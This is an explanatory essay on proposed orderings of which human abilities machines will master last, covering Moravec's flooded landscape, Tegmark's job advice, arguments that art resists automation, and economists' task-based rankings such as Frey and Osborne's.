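# Which human abilities machines master last: the proposed orderings and how they have held up

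## The landscape of human competence and what an ordering claims

People began ranking human abilities by their difficulty for machines almost as soon as there were electronic computers. Philosophers and AI researchers did this first, and economists later did it to work out which jobs were exposed to automation. Such a ranking, or ordering, sorts tasks by how late machines are expected to match people at them. Arithmetic is usually near the bottom. The tasks at the top have varied a good deal, but they have often included art and creative work.

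Intuition is a poor guide to which abilities machines will master last. Many tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, are easy for machines, and the reverse is true of many others, such as walking. This pattern is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives two more examples. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, although this is hard for a person to do mentally. People can easily draw a box round each cat in a photograph, but software did not catch up with them until the 2010s.

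### Moravec's flood

The best-known ordering comes from Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, which he finished in December 1997, seven months after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The paper describes a "landscape of human competence" in which arithmetic and rote memorization are lowlands, theorem proving and chess playing are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are high peaks. Computer performance is water rising over the land. It began to cover the lowlands around 1950, driving out human calculators and record clerks, and had reached the foothills by the late 1990s. Moravec wrote that, at the rate of the time, the peaks would be submerged within another half century, or by the late 2040s.

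Height in Moravec's landscape represents how good people are at an ability. He held that humans are strong in whatever has long mattered for survival and weak in things far removed from it, though others dispute this evolutionary argument. Everyone has the abilities at the peaks, while those in the foothills take great effort to learn and only a few people specialize in each.

The water represents what computers can do. Moravec argued that computers are universal machines whose potential extends evenly over all tasks, so the water is flat. This allows a description of people to serve as a forecast about machines, because water that rises everywhere at once must cover tasks in order of height. The heights no longer determine the order if the water can stand higher in one valley than in the next.

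Moravec could quantify the heights for only some abilities. Drawing on thirty years of computer vision, he estimated the computing power that various visual tasks need, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). One MIPS is enough to track a white line on a mottled background, ten to follow a complex grey patch, and a hundred to follow a road. He expected coarse three-dimensional awareness to take 1,000 MIPS and finding objects in clutter to take 10,000, but his data went no further. He had no such estimates for social interaction, so he placed it among the peaks based only on the argument about survival.

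### Tegmark's redrawing

Twenty years later Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, quoted the passage in *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book on the future of AI, and illustrated it. His caption defines elevation as "difficulty for computers" and the rising sea level as what computers are able to do. This slightly changes Moravec's metaphor, because height now measures how hard a task is for a machine, whatever the reason, rather than human competence. In a 2018 TED talk (transcript on Amara), Tegmark narrowed the definition further, to how hard it is for AI to do a task at human level.

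Tegmark's quotation also leaves out the sentence in which Moravec has everyone living on the mountaintops. The cut suits his use of the image, because the ground he thought still dry in 2017 was no longer ground that everyone occupied. In a passage quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0*, he counts machines as "good or excellent" at arithmetic, chess, theorem proving, stock picking, image captioning, driving, arcade games, Go, speech synthesis, speech transcription, translation and cancer diagnosis. He adds that critics who say none of this is real intelligence may retreat to whichever mountaintops are still above water. SuperSummary's commentary gives science and art as examples of what such critics think is out of reach.

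This landscape differs from the one Moravec drew with seven labels. Chess and theorem proving are under water, as he expected. So is driving, although it relies on perception and coordination, which he placed at the top. Science and art, which he did not mention, are now high ground. Moravec ranked a toddler's skills above a professor's, and this version partly reverses that order.

The same shift runs through the career advice in the book. Tegmark tells readers to choose professions that machines are currently bad at. He takes three questions from recent forecasts of automation, asking whether a job requires interacting with people and using social intelligence, whether it involves creativity and clever solutions, and whether it requires working in an unpredictable environment. The more times one can answer yes, the better. Creativity is the only one of the three without a counterpart among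 Moravec's peaks. Social intelligence is one of those peaks under another name, and the unpredictable environment covers much of what makes locomotion and hand-eye coordination hard outside a factory.

He uses the questions to derive a list of "relatively safe bets": teacher, nurse, doctor, dentist, scientist, entrepreneur, programmer, engineer, lawyer, social worker, clergy member, artist, hairdresser and massage therapist. He says the jobs of telemarketers, warehouse workers, cashiers, train operators, bakers and line cooks are disappearing, and those of truck, bus and taxi drivers are "likely to follow soon". He expects the jobs of paralegals, bookkeepers and tax accountants to remain, but with far fewer people in them. He also warns people off writing, film-making and acting, because they will compete with other people around the globe and very few will succeed. He doesn't expect serious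 competition from machines in those fields any time soon.

The advice is an ordering of jobs. It is cautious, covering only the near future and giving no years, but it is specific enough to be wrong. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that within a decade AI systems were writing complex code and producing prizewinning art and chart-topping songs. Whether this disproves the claim that "programmer" and "artist" were safe choices depends on whether the claim was about jobs or tasks, and people who quote the list tend not to say which.

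Tegmark added to Moravec's landscape a critical sea level, at which machines become able to design AI. Once the water passes that level, machines rather than people improve machines, and the water may quickly cover all the remaining land. He compared this with Alan Turing's result that a computer able to perform a certain minimum set of operations can, given enough time and memory, do anything that any other computer can. By analogy, a system intelligent enough to design AI could, given enough time and resources, make itself as good as any other intelligent entity at any goal. It could, for example, acquire better social skills.

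Tegmark argues by analogy, as he acknowledges, whereas Turing had a proof. The proviso about time and resources is also important, because a system that could acquire social skills in principle might need data or experiments that take a long time to obtain. But if he is right, every task higher than AI design would fall almost immediately after it, and the order among those tasks would hardly matter. The only height worth arguing about would be that of AI design itself, and it is not obvious when to say that the water has reached it. *AI: The Great Flood* (Thompson, 2023), a web page that sets the two versions of the landscape side by side, already asserted that AI was designing itself in both hardware and software, though few people in 2023 would have said that machines had taken over the work of AI researchers.

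### When a machine has mastered a task

In his book, Tegmark counts driving among the things machines do well, and elsewhere predicts that drivers' jobs will disappear "soon". The two statements are compatible only if they concern different achievements. Much of the disagreement over orderings comes from conflating such achievements, so it helps to distinguish three meanings of "mastered".

A task is feasible when a leading laboratory could build a system for it. It is at human level when a system matches people at it, and deployed when a system does it in ordinary use. Many tasks do not reach these stages in that order.

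When machines mastered translation depends heavily on the standard used. Moravec, writing in 1997, listed machines that "even translate languages" among existing successes, so on the feasible reading they could do the task before his article appeared. On the deployed reading, they were doing it by the time of Tegmark's book at the latest, since people had been pasting foreign web pages into free translators for years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, includes forecasts of human-level translation from thirteen of them. The median forecast gave it a 5% chance within one year, 30% within five and 80% within ten. Tegmark had counted translation as done in 2017, but by this forecast human-level translation was probably still more than five years off. Individual estimates for the five-year mark ranged from 5% to 75%. Some of that spread must be real disagreement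 about progress, but some may come from different ideas of which translator, working on which text, a machine has to match.

An ordering can reverse depending on whether mastery means daily use or parity with people. Machine translation was in daily use before the program AlphaGo beat the world's best players at the board game Go between 2015 and 2017, but it had not matched human translators by then.

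A claim that a machine is feasible can be hard to test because nobody may bother to build it. Moravec thought that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were close to matching human brainpower, but that no one would use them to imitate a person because it made no sense to use a twenty-million-dollar machine for one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought such machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

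Whether a machine has reached human level depends on which human it is compared with. Deep Blue had to beat the best chess player alive, while a speech transcriber might only have to keep pace with a competent typist. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that collects economic and education statistics, has tried to avoid a single threshold with its AI Capability Indicators. They describe levels of AI performance in nine domains, including creativity, social interaction and manipulation, and compare each with human skills. This is more informative than a yes or no, but the OECD issued the indicators in beta form because researchers and psychologists had not yet reached a firmer consensus on them.

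Deployment is easy to overcount, though it looks like the most solid of the three because it can be observed directly. Even where a whole task seems automated, according to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, people usually take on new subsidiary tasks so that the system can work. Workers once oiled the new machine, for example, and now a restaurant customer enters the order on a phone, unpaid, so that the waiter's task appears to have vanished. Deployment can also lag because of law, price or habit, regardless of how hard the task is, and such delays should not count as evidence against an ordering of difficulty.

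### Criteria that move

People also revise the test once a machine has passed it. Observers called the first electronic computers "giant brains" because they did work that had required human intelligence and years of training, but nobody says that of a pocket calculator. Moravec gave two reasons for the change. Computers were so bad at other tasks that their arithmetic stopped impressing people. People also do arithmetic laboriously, in small steps on paper, so they can see the mechanism, and a visible mechanism does not look like thought. Chess was different as long as good play remained mysterious from the outside. Kasparov spoke of an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue, while its builders, who knew how it worked, claimed only a large database, tuned scoring functions and raw speed.

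Tegmark calls this moving the goalposts, and in his view some critics define intelligence as whatever computers still cannot do. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, an article by Deni Ellis Béchard published in Scientific American towards the end of 2025, collects later cases. Chess was treated as a proxy for thinking until 1997 and then counted for less. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart, the result barely made the news. Béchard also reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people redefine real intelligence to keep something for themselves, and dismiss whatever no longer counts as mere mechanism.

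That is too harsh as a general account. AI researchers cared about chess only because they supposed that a machine able to play it well could do much else. But Deep Blue, as Tegmark notes, could not have beaten a four-year-old at noughts and crosses, so researchers were right to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. It is fair to revise a view of what intelligence consists in this way, but unfair to use the revision to deny that machines mastered chess or that a forecast about a named task came true.

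The choice of criterion can have commercial consequences. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology last until OpenAI reaches AGI, and a panel of experts has to verify any announcement that it has. The panel will have to decide what "most" means, and anyone scoring an ordering has to make similar decisions. The only sound way to do this is to write the criterion down before looking at the result.

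### Scoring an ordering

Once a criterion is fixed, an ordering can be tested by its concordance, the share of task pairs that machines mastered in the predicted order. A pair counts only if the ordering ranks one task above the other and we know which one machines mastered first. A perfect ordering scores 1, a completely reversed one scores 0, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

Suppose that in 2000 a forecaster expected machines to master egg grading first, then piano tuning, then shirt folding, and finally jingle writing. Suppose also (the dates are invented) that machines mastered egg grading in 2008, jingle writing in 2017 and piano tuning in 2021, and still cannot fold shirts in 2026. The four tasks form six pairs.

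| Pair | Predicted first | Mastered first | As predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs, pianos | Eggs | Eggs (2008 against 2021) | Yes |
| Eggs, shirts | Eggs | Eggs (shirts still to come) | Yes |
| Eggs, jingles | Eggs | Eggs (2008 against 2017) | Yes |
| Pianos, shirts | Pianos | Pianos (shirts still to come) | Yes |
| Pianos, jingles | Pianos | Jingles (2017 against 2021) | No |
| Shirts, jingles | Shirts | Jingles (shirts still to come) | No |

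Four of the six pairs came out as predicted, a concordance of 0.67. Shirt folding has no date, but its pairs still count because machines can only master it after the other three tasks. Leaving out unmastered tasks would be a mistake, because they are often the ones on which an ordering was most wrong. A pair has to be set aside only when both tasks are still unmastered. If piano tuning were also unmastered in 2026, its pair with shirt folding would drop out and the score would be three out of five, or 0.6.

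A score of 0.67 is weak evidence of forecasting skill when the ordering covers only four tasks. Four tasks can be ranked in 24 ways, and nine of those would have scored 0.67 or higher, so a ranking chosen at random had more than a one-in-three chance of doing as well.

Moravec's ordering has seven labels at three heights. He did not rank tasks at the same height against each other, which leaves sixteen pairs to compare. By the time he wrote, machines had mastered arithmetic, memorization and, that May, chess. This had already settled in his favour the thirteen pairs that set one of those three against a higher task. The other three pairs were predictions that machines would master theorem proving before locomotion, before hand-eye coordination and before social interaction. The landscape is a persuasive summary of the first fifty years of computing, but it made far fewer predictions that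 could still fail than its fame suggests. Tegmark's informal list of safe and unsafe jobs made a good deal more.

### The order and the dates

Concordance depends only on the order of the dates, so moving all the invented dates above back by twenty years would not change the score. This is useful because Moravec's passage combines two claims that rest on different grounds, and either could be true without the other. The first is that machines will master the abilities in the lowlands first and those on the peaks last. The second is that they will master those on the peaks by the late 2040s.

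Moravec bases the order on his view of what human beings are good at, and the dates on hardware. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) states that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. His calculation starts with the human retina, which performs about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for a whole human mind. Computers were doubling in power each year, and on that trend Moravec expected home computers to reach the required power before 2030, nearly two decades before the end of the half century he had allowed.

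Commentators immediately challenged Moravec's numbers. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), the neural-computing researcher Anders Sandberg objects that the retina is an unusual tissue to extrapolate from, and that the estimate is one or two orders of magnitude too small if one counts neurons instead of volume. With computing power doubling yearly, a hundredfold error delays every peak's date by about seven years but doesn't change the order.

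The economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's evidence that progress follows computer speed, which came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson wrote that many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they thought computing power limited them, and had worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, faster machines need not bring progress on knowledge-limited problems. Moravec answered that most human intuition is unconscious and needs vast computing as well as vast stores of knowledge. When pressed, he allowed that other bottlenecks might appear in extreme cases, but maintained that computing power set the pace of progress at the time.

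Hanson was disputing the dates, but his argument also undermines the order. If some tasks wait for computing and others for knowledge, there are at least two water levels, and a high peak could go under early if someone found an ample supply of whatever it was waiting for. Moravec's own main example, chess, supports this. The chess chips in IBM's Deep Blue did work worth about 3 million MIPS, at a time when ordinary AI programs ran on a few hundred. By that measure chess, a foothill in Moravec's landscape, was far more demanding than the road-following and object-finding on his vision ladder. Machines mastered it before ordinary AI programs had that much computing because, as Moravec himself explains, its prestige attracted the money of large computer companies and the talents of machine designers.

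## Why art and creativity were thought to be hard for machines

Art does not appear on Moravec's landscape, and his argument from survival gives no clear reason to place it high or low. People who expected machines to master art late had other reasons, most of which predate his paper. They argued that a machine cannot originate anything, that art has to come from feeling, that a composer or poet needs life experience, and that nobody can write down what makes a work good or original.

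Some of these arguments are about the work and others are about its maker. People can test the claim that a machine's poems will be bad by reading them. Reading can't settle the claim that a poem isn't creative unless its author felt something, because someone who believes this can still admit that the poem is excellent. Only arguments about the work give a reason to rank art among the last abilities machines will master, yet people have often defended that ranking with arguments about the maker.

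### Origination

Ada Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator* (1843), gave the classic statement of the view that machines cannot create anything new. Her notes accompany an article on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and does only what we know how to tell it to do. The argument is that a machine merely carries out a program that a person wrote, so whatever is new in the output came from the person.

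Lovelace's objection was about who deserves the credit for what a machine produces, and she did not infer from it that machines could not make art. In an earlier note she wrote that the engine might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" of any complexity, provided someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form it could work on. She also saw that one could invent arbitrary laws, run the engine on them and get results that nobody would otherwise have thought of, though she expected this to be little more than an amusement.

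By the time Turing (1950) replied, the objection had also become a claim about what machines produce, that they can never do anything really new or never take us by surprise. Turing wrote that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had worked out what to expect in a hurried and slipshod way. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to assume, wrongly, that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once, and so to overlook how much can be new in merely working them out.

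A program can surprise people without being creative, though. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing mentioned a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones.

Turing's better reply was a proposal to build a simple "child machine" and educate it. He expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, so it would be odd to say that the machine does only what we know how to order it to do. A person would still write the original program, but the machine would acquire habits that nobody wrote. One can object that those habits came from the teaching, but most artists also learned from others, and Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

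The mathematician Max Newman thought the belief that a machine cannot do anything radically new should be investigated by experiment. He said so in a seminar with Turing and others in Manchester in October 1949, recorded in the notes *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Experiments can test whether a machine's output is new, but testing Lovelace's own claim would require a way to tell whether the novelty came from the machine or from its programmer.

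Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test in 2001. A machine passes if it produces some output through a process it can repeat, rather than a hardware fluke, and its designer cannot explain how it did so from its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions. Anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources may stand in for the designer. Turing's number program would fail because he could trace every step.

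The Lovelace test measures how well people understand a machine rather than how original its work is. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist who proposed a replacement in 2014, objected that no machine could ever pass, because anyone with the resources to build a system also has the resources to explain its output. Requiring a more illuminating explanation than a trace of every step makes the test too easy, because a badly written program that baffles its own author might pass by producing rubbish. Today's language models fall between these readings, since their designers can describe the training procedure completely but usually cannot say why a model produced one line of a poem rather than another.

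### Combining, exploring and transforming

Whether a machine can make something new also depends on how new it has to be. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three ways of arriving at a new idea. The first is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they pictured the atom as a small solar system. The second is to explore the possibilities within a style or theory's existing rules, as Bach did when he wrote preludes and fugues in every major and minor key. The third is to transform the rules themselves, which allows ideas that the old rules excluded. Arnold Schoenberg did this when he gave up the home key around which earlier composers had organised their music.

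A computer can generate millions of random combinations, but picking out the few worth keeping is difficult. It is well suited to exploration once somebody has spelled out the rules. Lovelace's objection is strongest against transformation, because a program that follows its programmer's rules seems to have no way to go beyond them.

Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON showed how far exploration could go. Cohen, an established British painter, began work on it in California in the early 1970s and continued until he died in 2016. He wrote rules for the program rather than giving it pictures to copy. The first rules covered such things as telling a closed shape from an open one, and in the 1980s he wrote rules for how a human body fits together and which parts of a figure hide others. AARON made some of its choices within those rules at random, so each drawing was new. The Tate and other museums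 exhibited the results, though it is hard to say how much of their interest was in the drawings and how much was in the fact that a program had made them.

Boden noticed that AARON could draw an acrobat with one arm hidden from view but not a one-armed acrobat, because Cohen had written the rule that people have two arms and the program could not change it. Cohen similarly said he would not regard AARON as creative until it did things that were not a direct result of what he had put into it. By then the program had been producing drawings that people were glad to hang on their walls for many years. The quality of the drawings did not answer Lovelace, who had objected that a machine could not originate anything.

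### Feeling

Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon, gave the best-known version of the argument from feeling in a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons in London in June 1949. In the passage that Turing quotes, Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto out of what it had thought and felt, rather than "by the chance fall of symbols", and know that it had written it. He concluded that no machine equals a brain, because he believed no mechanism could feel pleasure or grief. At most it could signal them artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance".

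Jefferson allowed that symbols might fall into the shape of a sonnet by chance, and he said in advance that this would not count. He was not forecasting that computers would never write sonnets, so a computer that wrote many good ones would not affect his argument.

Turing replied that other people can't meet Jefferson's standard either. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, the same is true of a neighbour. In practice we avoid the problem by adopting what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He suggested judging a machine by asking it questions, as examiners do with a student who may have learnt something parrot-fashion. In his example, an examiner asks the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The author answers that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to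 be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine an easy contrivance if it could keep up answers like these.

The philosopher Wolfe Mays was not persuaded by Turing. He wrote in *Can Machines Think?* (1952) that if a machine said "I feel toothache", we would not take it as we take the same words from a person, and might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. This is a fair point against Turing's comparison, because we have more to go on with other people than their answers. They have bodies like ours and behave as we do when something hurts. But the dispute is entirely about the maker, so both men could have agreed on how good a machine's sonnets would be.

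The argument that machines would master art late because it requires feeling assumes that emotion is harder to mechanise than reason. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, rejected this assumption in his essay *Music, Mind, and Meaning*. He wrote that emotion might be deeper than reason in that it evolved earlier, but that this need not make it harder to understand. He thought that people knew more about emotion than about reason, because emotions are easy to notice while the processes that produce ideas stay hidden. Moravec later assumed instead that the abilities with the longest evolutionary history are the hardest to reproduce.

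### A life lived in the world

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program would eventually write beautiful music, but not soon. He argued that music is a language of emotions, so a program without emotions as complex as ours could produce only shallow imitations of the form of earlier music. To write as Chopin or Bach did, it would have to live in the world on its own and feel what happened to it there. On this view, moving music gets its meaning from what the composer has lived through, and programs have lived through nothing, so their music will not move us.

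People can check this conclusion by listening. Hofstadter later told the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that he would have staked his life on it. He especially scorned the idea that a mass-produced twenty-dollar "music box" might soon turn out new pieces that Chopin or Bach could have written.

In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter recalls that in the spring of 1995 he came across a mazurka in the style of Chopin by a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI. David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had been working on the program since 1981. According to The Independent, he started it to analyse his own music when he had writer's block, and it went on to generate ten symphonies, including a "Mozart's 42nd" that premiered in Santa Cruz.

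EMI chopped up a composer's works and reassembled the fragments into a new piece. To keep the result coherent, each voice had to flow from one fragment to the next much as it did in the source pieces, and each fragment had to sit in a position similar to its original one. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, in which the shape of a piece has to fit its neighbours and the picture on it has to make sense where it lies. He writes that if he had only read about the method, he would have paid it little or no attention.

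Hofstadter was shaken when he played a mazurka that the computer program EMI had composed in the style of Chopin. It seemed to him nostalgic and a little Polish, and neither plagiarised nor emotionally empty. He is more guarded in *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, where he says he might not have accepted it as a lost Chopin mazurka but would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin wrote it. He then took EMI on a lecture tour and asked audiences to tell its pieces from real ones. With short pieces in the style of Bach, about a third of the audience usually got it wrong. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, nearly all the composition and theory teachers thought that EMI's mazurka was by Chopin and that Chopin's was by the computer.

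A show of hands in a lecture hall is a loose experiment, and the two-thirds who recognised Bach could evidently hear a difference. The performance also affected what people thought of a piece. EMI's first album, *Bach by Design*, used a computer-controlled piano, and in the Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music*, Cope complains that the first three reviews focused on the stiff performance and barely covered the composition. Smoliar (1994) concluded in *Computers Compose Music, But Do We Listen?* that audiences listen to performances, whose quality often matters more than whether a genius, a hack or a program wrote the notes.

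Even so, Hofstadter accepted that the prediction was in doubt. He considered three gloomy explanations: that Chopin, music itself, or the human mind was shallower than he had thought. Cope was untroubled, and in Pacific Standard's *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer* he replies that there was not much special about Mozart and that the great composers were indeed clever manipulators of notes.

A less gloomy explanation is that some of the feeling in EMI's mazurka may have been Chopin's. EMI had no life to draw on, but all of its material for the piece came from him, and his experience may have shaped the musical phrases it recombined. If so, the premise that moving music depends on somebody's life survives, but the conclusion does not, because that person need not be the composer of the new piece. This also explains why EMI did not settle the question of origination. It combined and explored within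 styles that people had invented, and it never produced a style of its own that anyone took up.

The abstract of Hofstadter's talk *Musical Pattern Versus Musical Meaning* suggests that musical meaning derives largely from the emotions of the person who first conceived the notes. If so, EMI's mazurka lacks meaning however it sounds, and no listening test could refute Hofstadter's claim. But this is Jefferson's argument again, applied to music, and it no longer predicts anything about what audiences will enjoy.

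Hofstadter changed his mind about much more in 2023. He had sharply criticized OpenAI's earlier language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim, he called it a "misleading and misled opinion" that everything ChatGPT produces is meaningless. He argued that symbols acquire meaning when they track things in the real world coherently and over a long time. He thought ChatGPT's words mostly do this, despite blunders such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3n+1 is odd, whereas the words in a random sentence generator he had written in the 1960s did not. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, and that ideas imply thinking and perhaps some degree of consciousness, though he called this a slippery slope and did not claim to know how far down it we are. The Decoder's *Douglas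 Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* reports that he had never believed a network that works only in a forward direction could think deeply, and that he now considered this view naive.

His concession is about language and isn't a retraction of everything he had said about music, but it weakens the premise of the old argument. If a chatbot's words can mean something because they track the world, even though the chatbot has never walked around in it, then music may also have sources of meaning other than the composer's life.

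### A target nobody can write down

Minsky thought all such arguments started from a mistake about people. In "Why People Think Computers Can't" (1982), he observed that most people regard creativity as a gift nobody can explain, and infer that a machine cannot have it because somebody can explain how the machine works. He saw no great difference between creative and ordinary thought. He suggested that outstanding artists and scientists combine mastery of a field and intense motivation with better ways of learning, which develop early and out of sight, so the results look like magic. Our ignorance of how we get ideas is no evidence that a machine could not get them the same way. He added that we understand ordinary ideas hardly any better than brilliant ones.

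If he was right, creativity is no mystery in principle, but in 1982 nobody knew how to write the instructions a programmer would need. This is the remaining argument for placing art high, and the most practical. To improve at a task, a computer needs some measure of success. The rules of chess supply one, but nobody can write a formula that gives good poems a high score and bad poems a low one. Originality is even harder to score, because a work can be unlike everything before it and still be worthless.

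This argument concerns the product, and early work on computer art supported it. In 1991 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims published a system that bred pictures by randomly changing the formulas that generated them, displaying the variants, and breeding the next generation from the ones a viewer picked. The changes could produce images quite unlike anything Sims had foreseen, which partly fits Boden's third kind of creativity. But a person had to make every choice. Boden concluded in 1998 that AI would find it easier to generate new ideas than to evaluate them. The economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne later counted originality among the bottlenecks they expected to protect jobs.

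Generative models avoid this difficulty by learning the target from people. The usual method has two stages, and the first uses examples. To train a language model, engineers show it part of a passage from a vast collection of text, and it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If it gave the actual next word a probability of p, its penalty is −log p, which is large when p is small. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this billions of times. For images, engineers often add random noise to a picture and train the model to work out what they added. The trained model then makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In both cases the engineers write down a precise target, but that target is only to match the examples, so any taste in the result comes from the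 people who made the examples.

Matching examples gives a model that can produce what people make, good and bad alike. The second stage uses ratings to steer it towards what they prefer:

1. The model produces two answers, A and B, to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Engineers train a second model to give each answer a score, r(A) and r(B), and take the probability that a person prefers A to be 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices that people made.
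3. The engineers adjust the original model so that its answers get higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from what it learned in the first stage.

No one has to explain why A is better than B. The scoring model contains the answer in some form, but it is spread across a very large number of internal values that nobody wrote and that are hard to interpret.

A simulated backflip shows the advantage of learning from human judgements more clearly than a poem does. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define. People compared pairs of short clips and chose the better one about 900 times, which took less than an hour, and the robot learned to do it from their choices. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a good backflip, which worked but produced a less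 graceful one.

Turing anticipated much of this. He described learning as a search for behaviour that "will satisfy the teacher", and he trained a child machine with rewards and punishments. He also saw that these would not be enough on their own, because a pupil cannot get more information from them than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows to learn it. Generative models avoid this problem because they learn mostly from examples. A few thousand ratings would never teach a machine English, but a machine that already writes English can learn from them which of its answers people like.

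The argument therefore fails as a reason to think that machines cannot make art people enjoy, and in blind comparisons people have often been unable to tell generated works from human ones. It holds up better for originality, because a model trained to match examples learns what is typical of them, and training on ratings can narrow its range further. Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that tuning language models on human preferences made their outputs substantially less diverse than training them on example answers alone. A person can ask for something stranger or hire more adventurous raters, but the ratings still reflect what somebody already likes. When Schoenberg conducted a concert of his own and his pupils' music in Vienna in 1913, the audience fought and the police had to step in. A model tuned on that audience's preferences would have learned to write conventional tonal music.

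## Rankings drawn from what jobs require

Economists came to the question by studying wages. From the 1970s, American employers wanted more graduates as they bought more computers. The usual explanation, that technology favours skilled workers, described this pattern without identifying its cause. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, looked for the cause by breaking jobs into tasks and asking which tasks a computer could do. The US Department of Labor already kept detailed descriptions of what each occupation involves, so anyone with a theory of what suits computers could rank occupations as well as tasks.

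### Rules that nobody can state

Autor and colleagues call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, regardless of how dull or easy people find it. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line is routine, and so is much of what bookkeepers and telephone operators used to do. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque are minor chores for most adults, but both counted as non-routine because nobody knew how to write the rules for them. Tasks that demand creativity, general problem-solving or complex communication were also non-routine for this reason.

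The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Nobody learns to drive from the theory of the motor car, and a reader can take in a poem without knowing any rules of rhyme and metre. Autor later named this Polanyi's paradox in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. If a computer needs explicit instructions, people can't program it to follow rules that they themselves follow but can't state.

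Unlike Moravec's argument from survival, Polanyi's paradox explains why both perception and art were hard for computers. But the difficulty it describes lies in programming rather than in the tasks themselves, so a non-routine task stays out of reach only while a programmer has to supply the rules. Autor and colleagues recognized this, writing that such tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers. In a footnote they mentioned neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, but judged that these had played little part in the computer revolution by then.

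Their distinction described past changes in work well. They combined official job descriptions with census and survey data on American workers from 1960 to 1998, and found that routine work declined from the 1970s while non-routine analytic and interactive work grew. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that were computerising fastest, and were small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before computers had spread. But as an ordering, the distinction has only two ranks. Composing a symphony and turning across traffic both count as non-routine, and the theory doesn't indicate which of them machines will master first.

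In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Levy and Murnane used the example of a driver turning left across oncoming traffic. They thought the driver has to take so much into account that it is "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" involved. Frey and Osborne quoted the passage in *The Future of Employment* (2013) and pointed out that in October 2010, six years after the book came out, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

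Levy and Murnane were largely right that driving could not be reduced to a set of rules, but wrong to infer that machines therefore could not drive. Engineers never found a complete set of rules for turning left. Instead, they gave cars better sensors and detailed maps, and collected vast amounts of data on what drivers do for software to learn from.

### Scoring 702 occupations

Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine learning researcher, concluded that the line between routine and non-routine work no longer marked the limit of automation. They argued that engineers could already automate almost any task for which they had enough data, unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks:

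- **Perception and manipulation.** Robots had trouble identifying objects in clutter, handling irregular ones and recovering after they dropped something. A home was therefore much harder for them than a warehouse.
- **Creative intelligence.** They shared Boden's view that machines would find it easier to generate ideas than to evaluate them, and added that creative values vary between cultures and change over time.
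- **Social intelligence.** Negotiation, persuasion and care depend on common sense that people find hard to articulate. Programs had not even managed to pass for human in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test.

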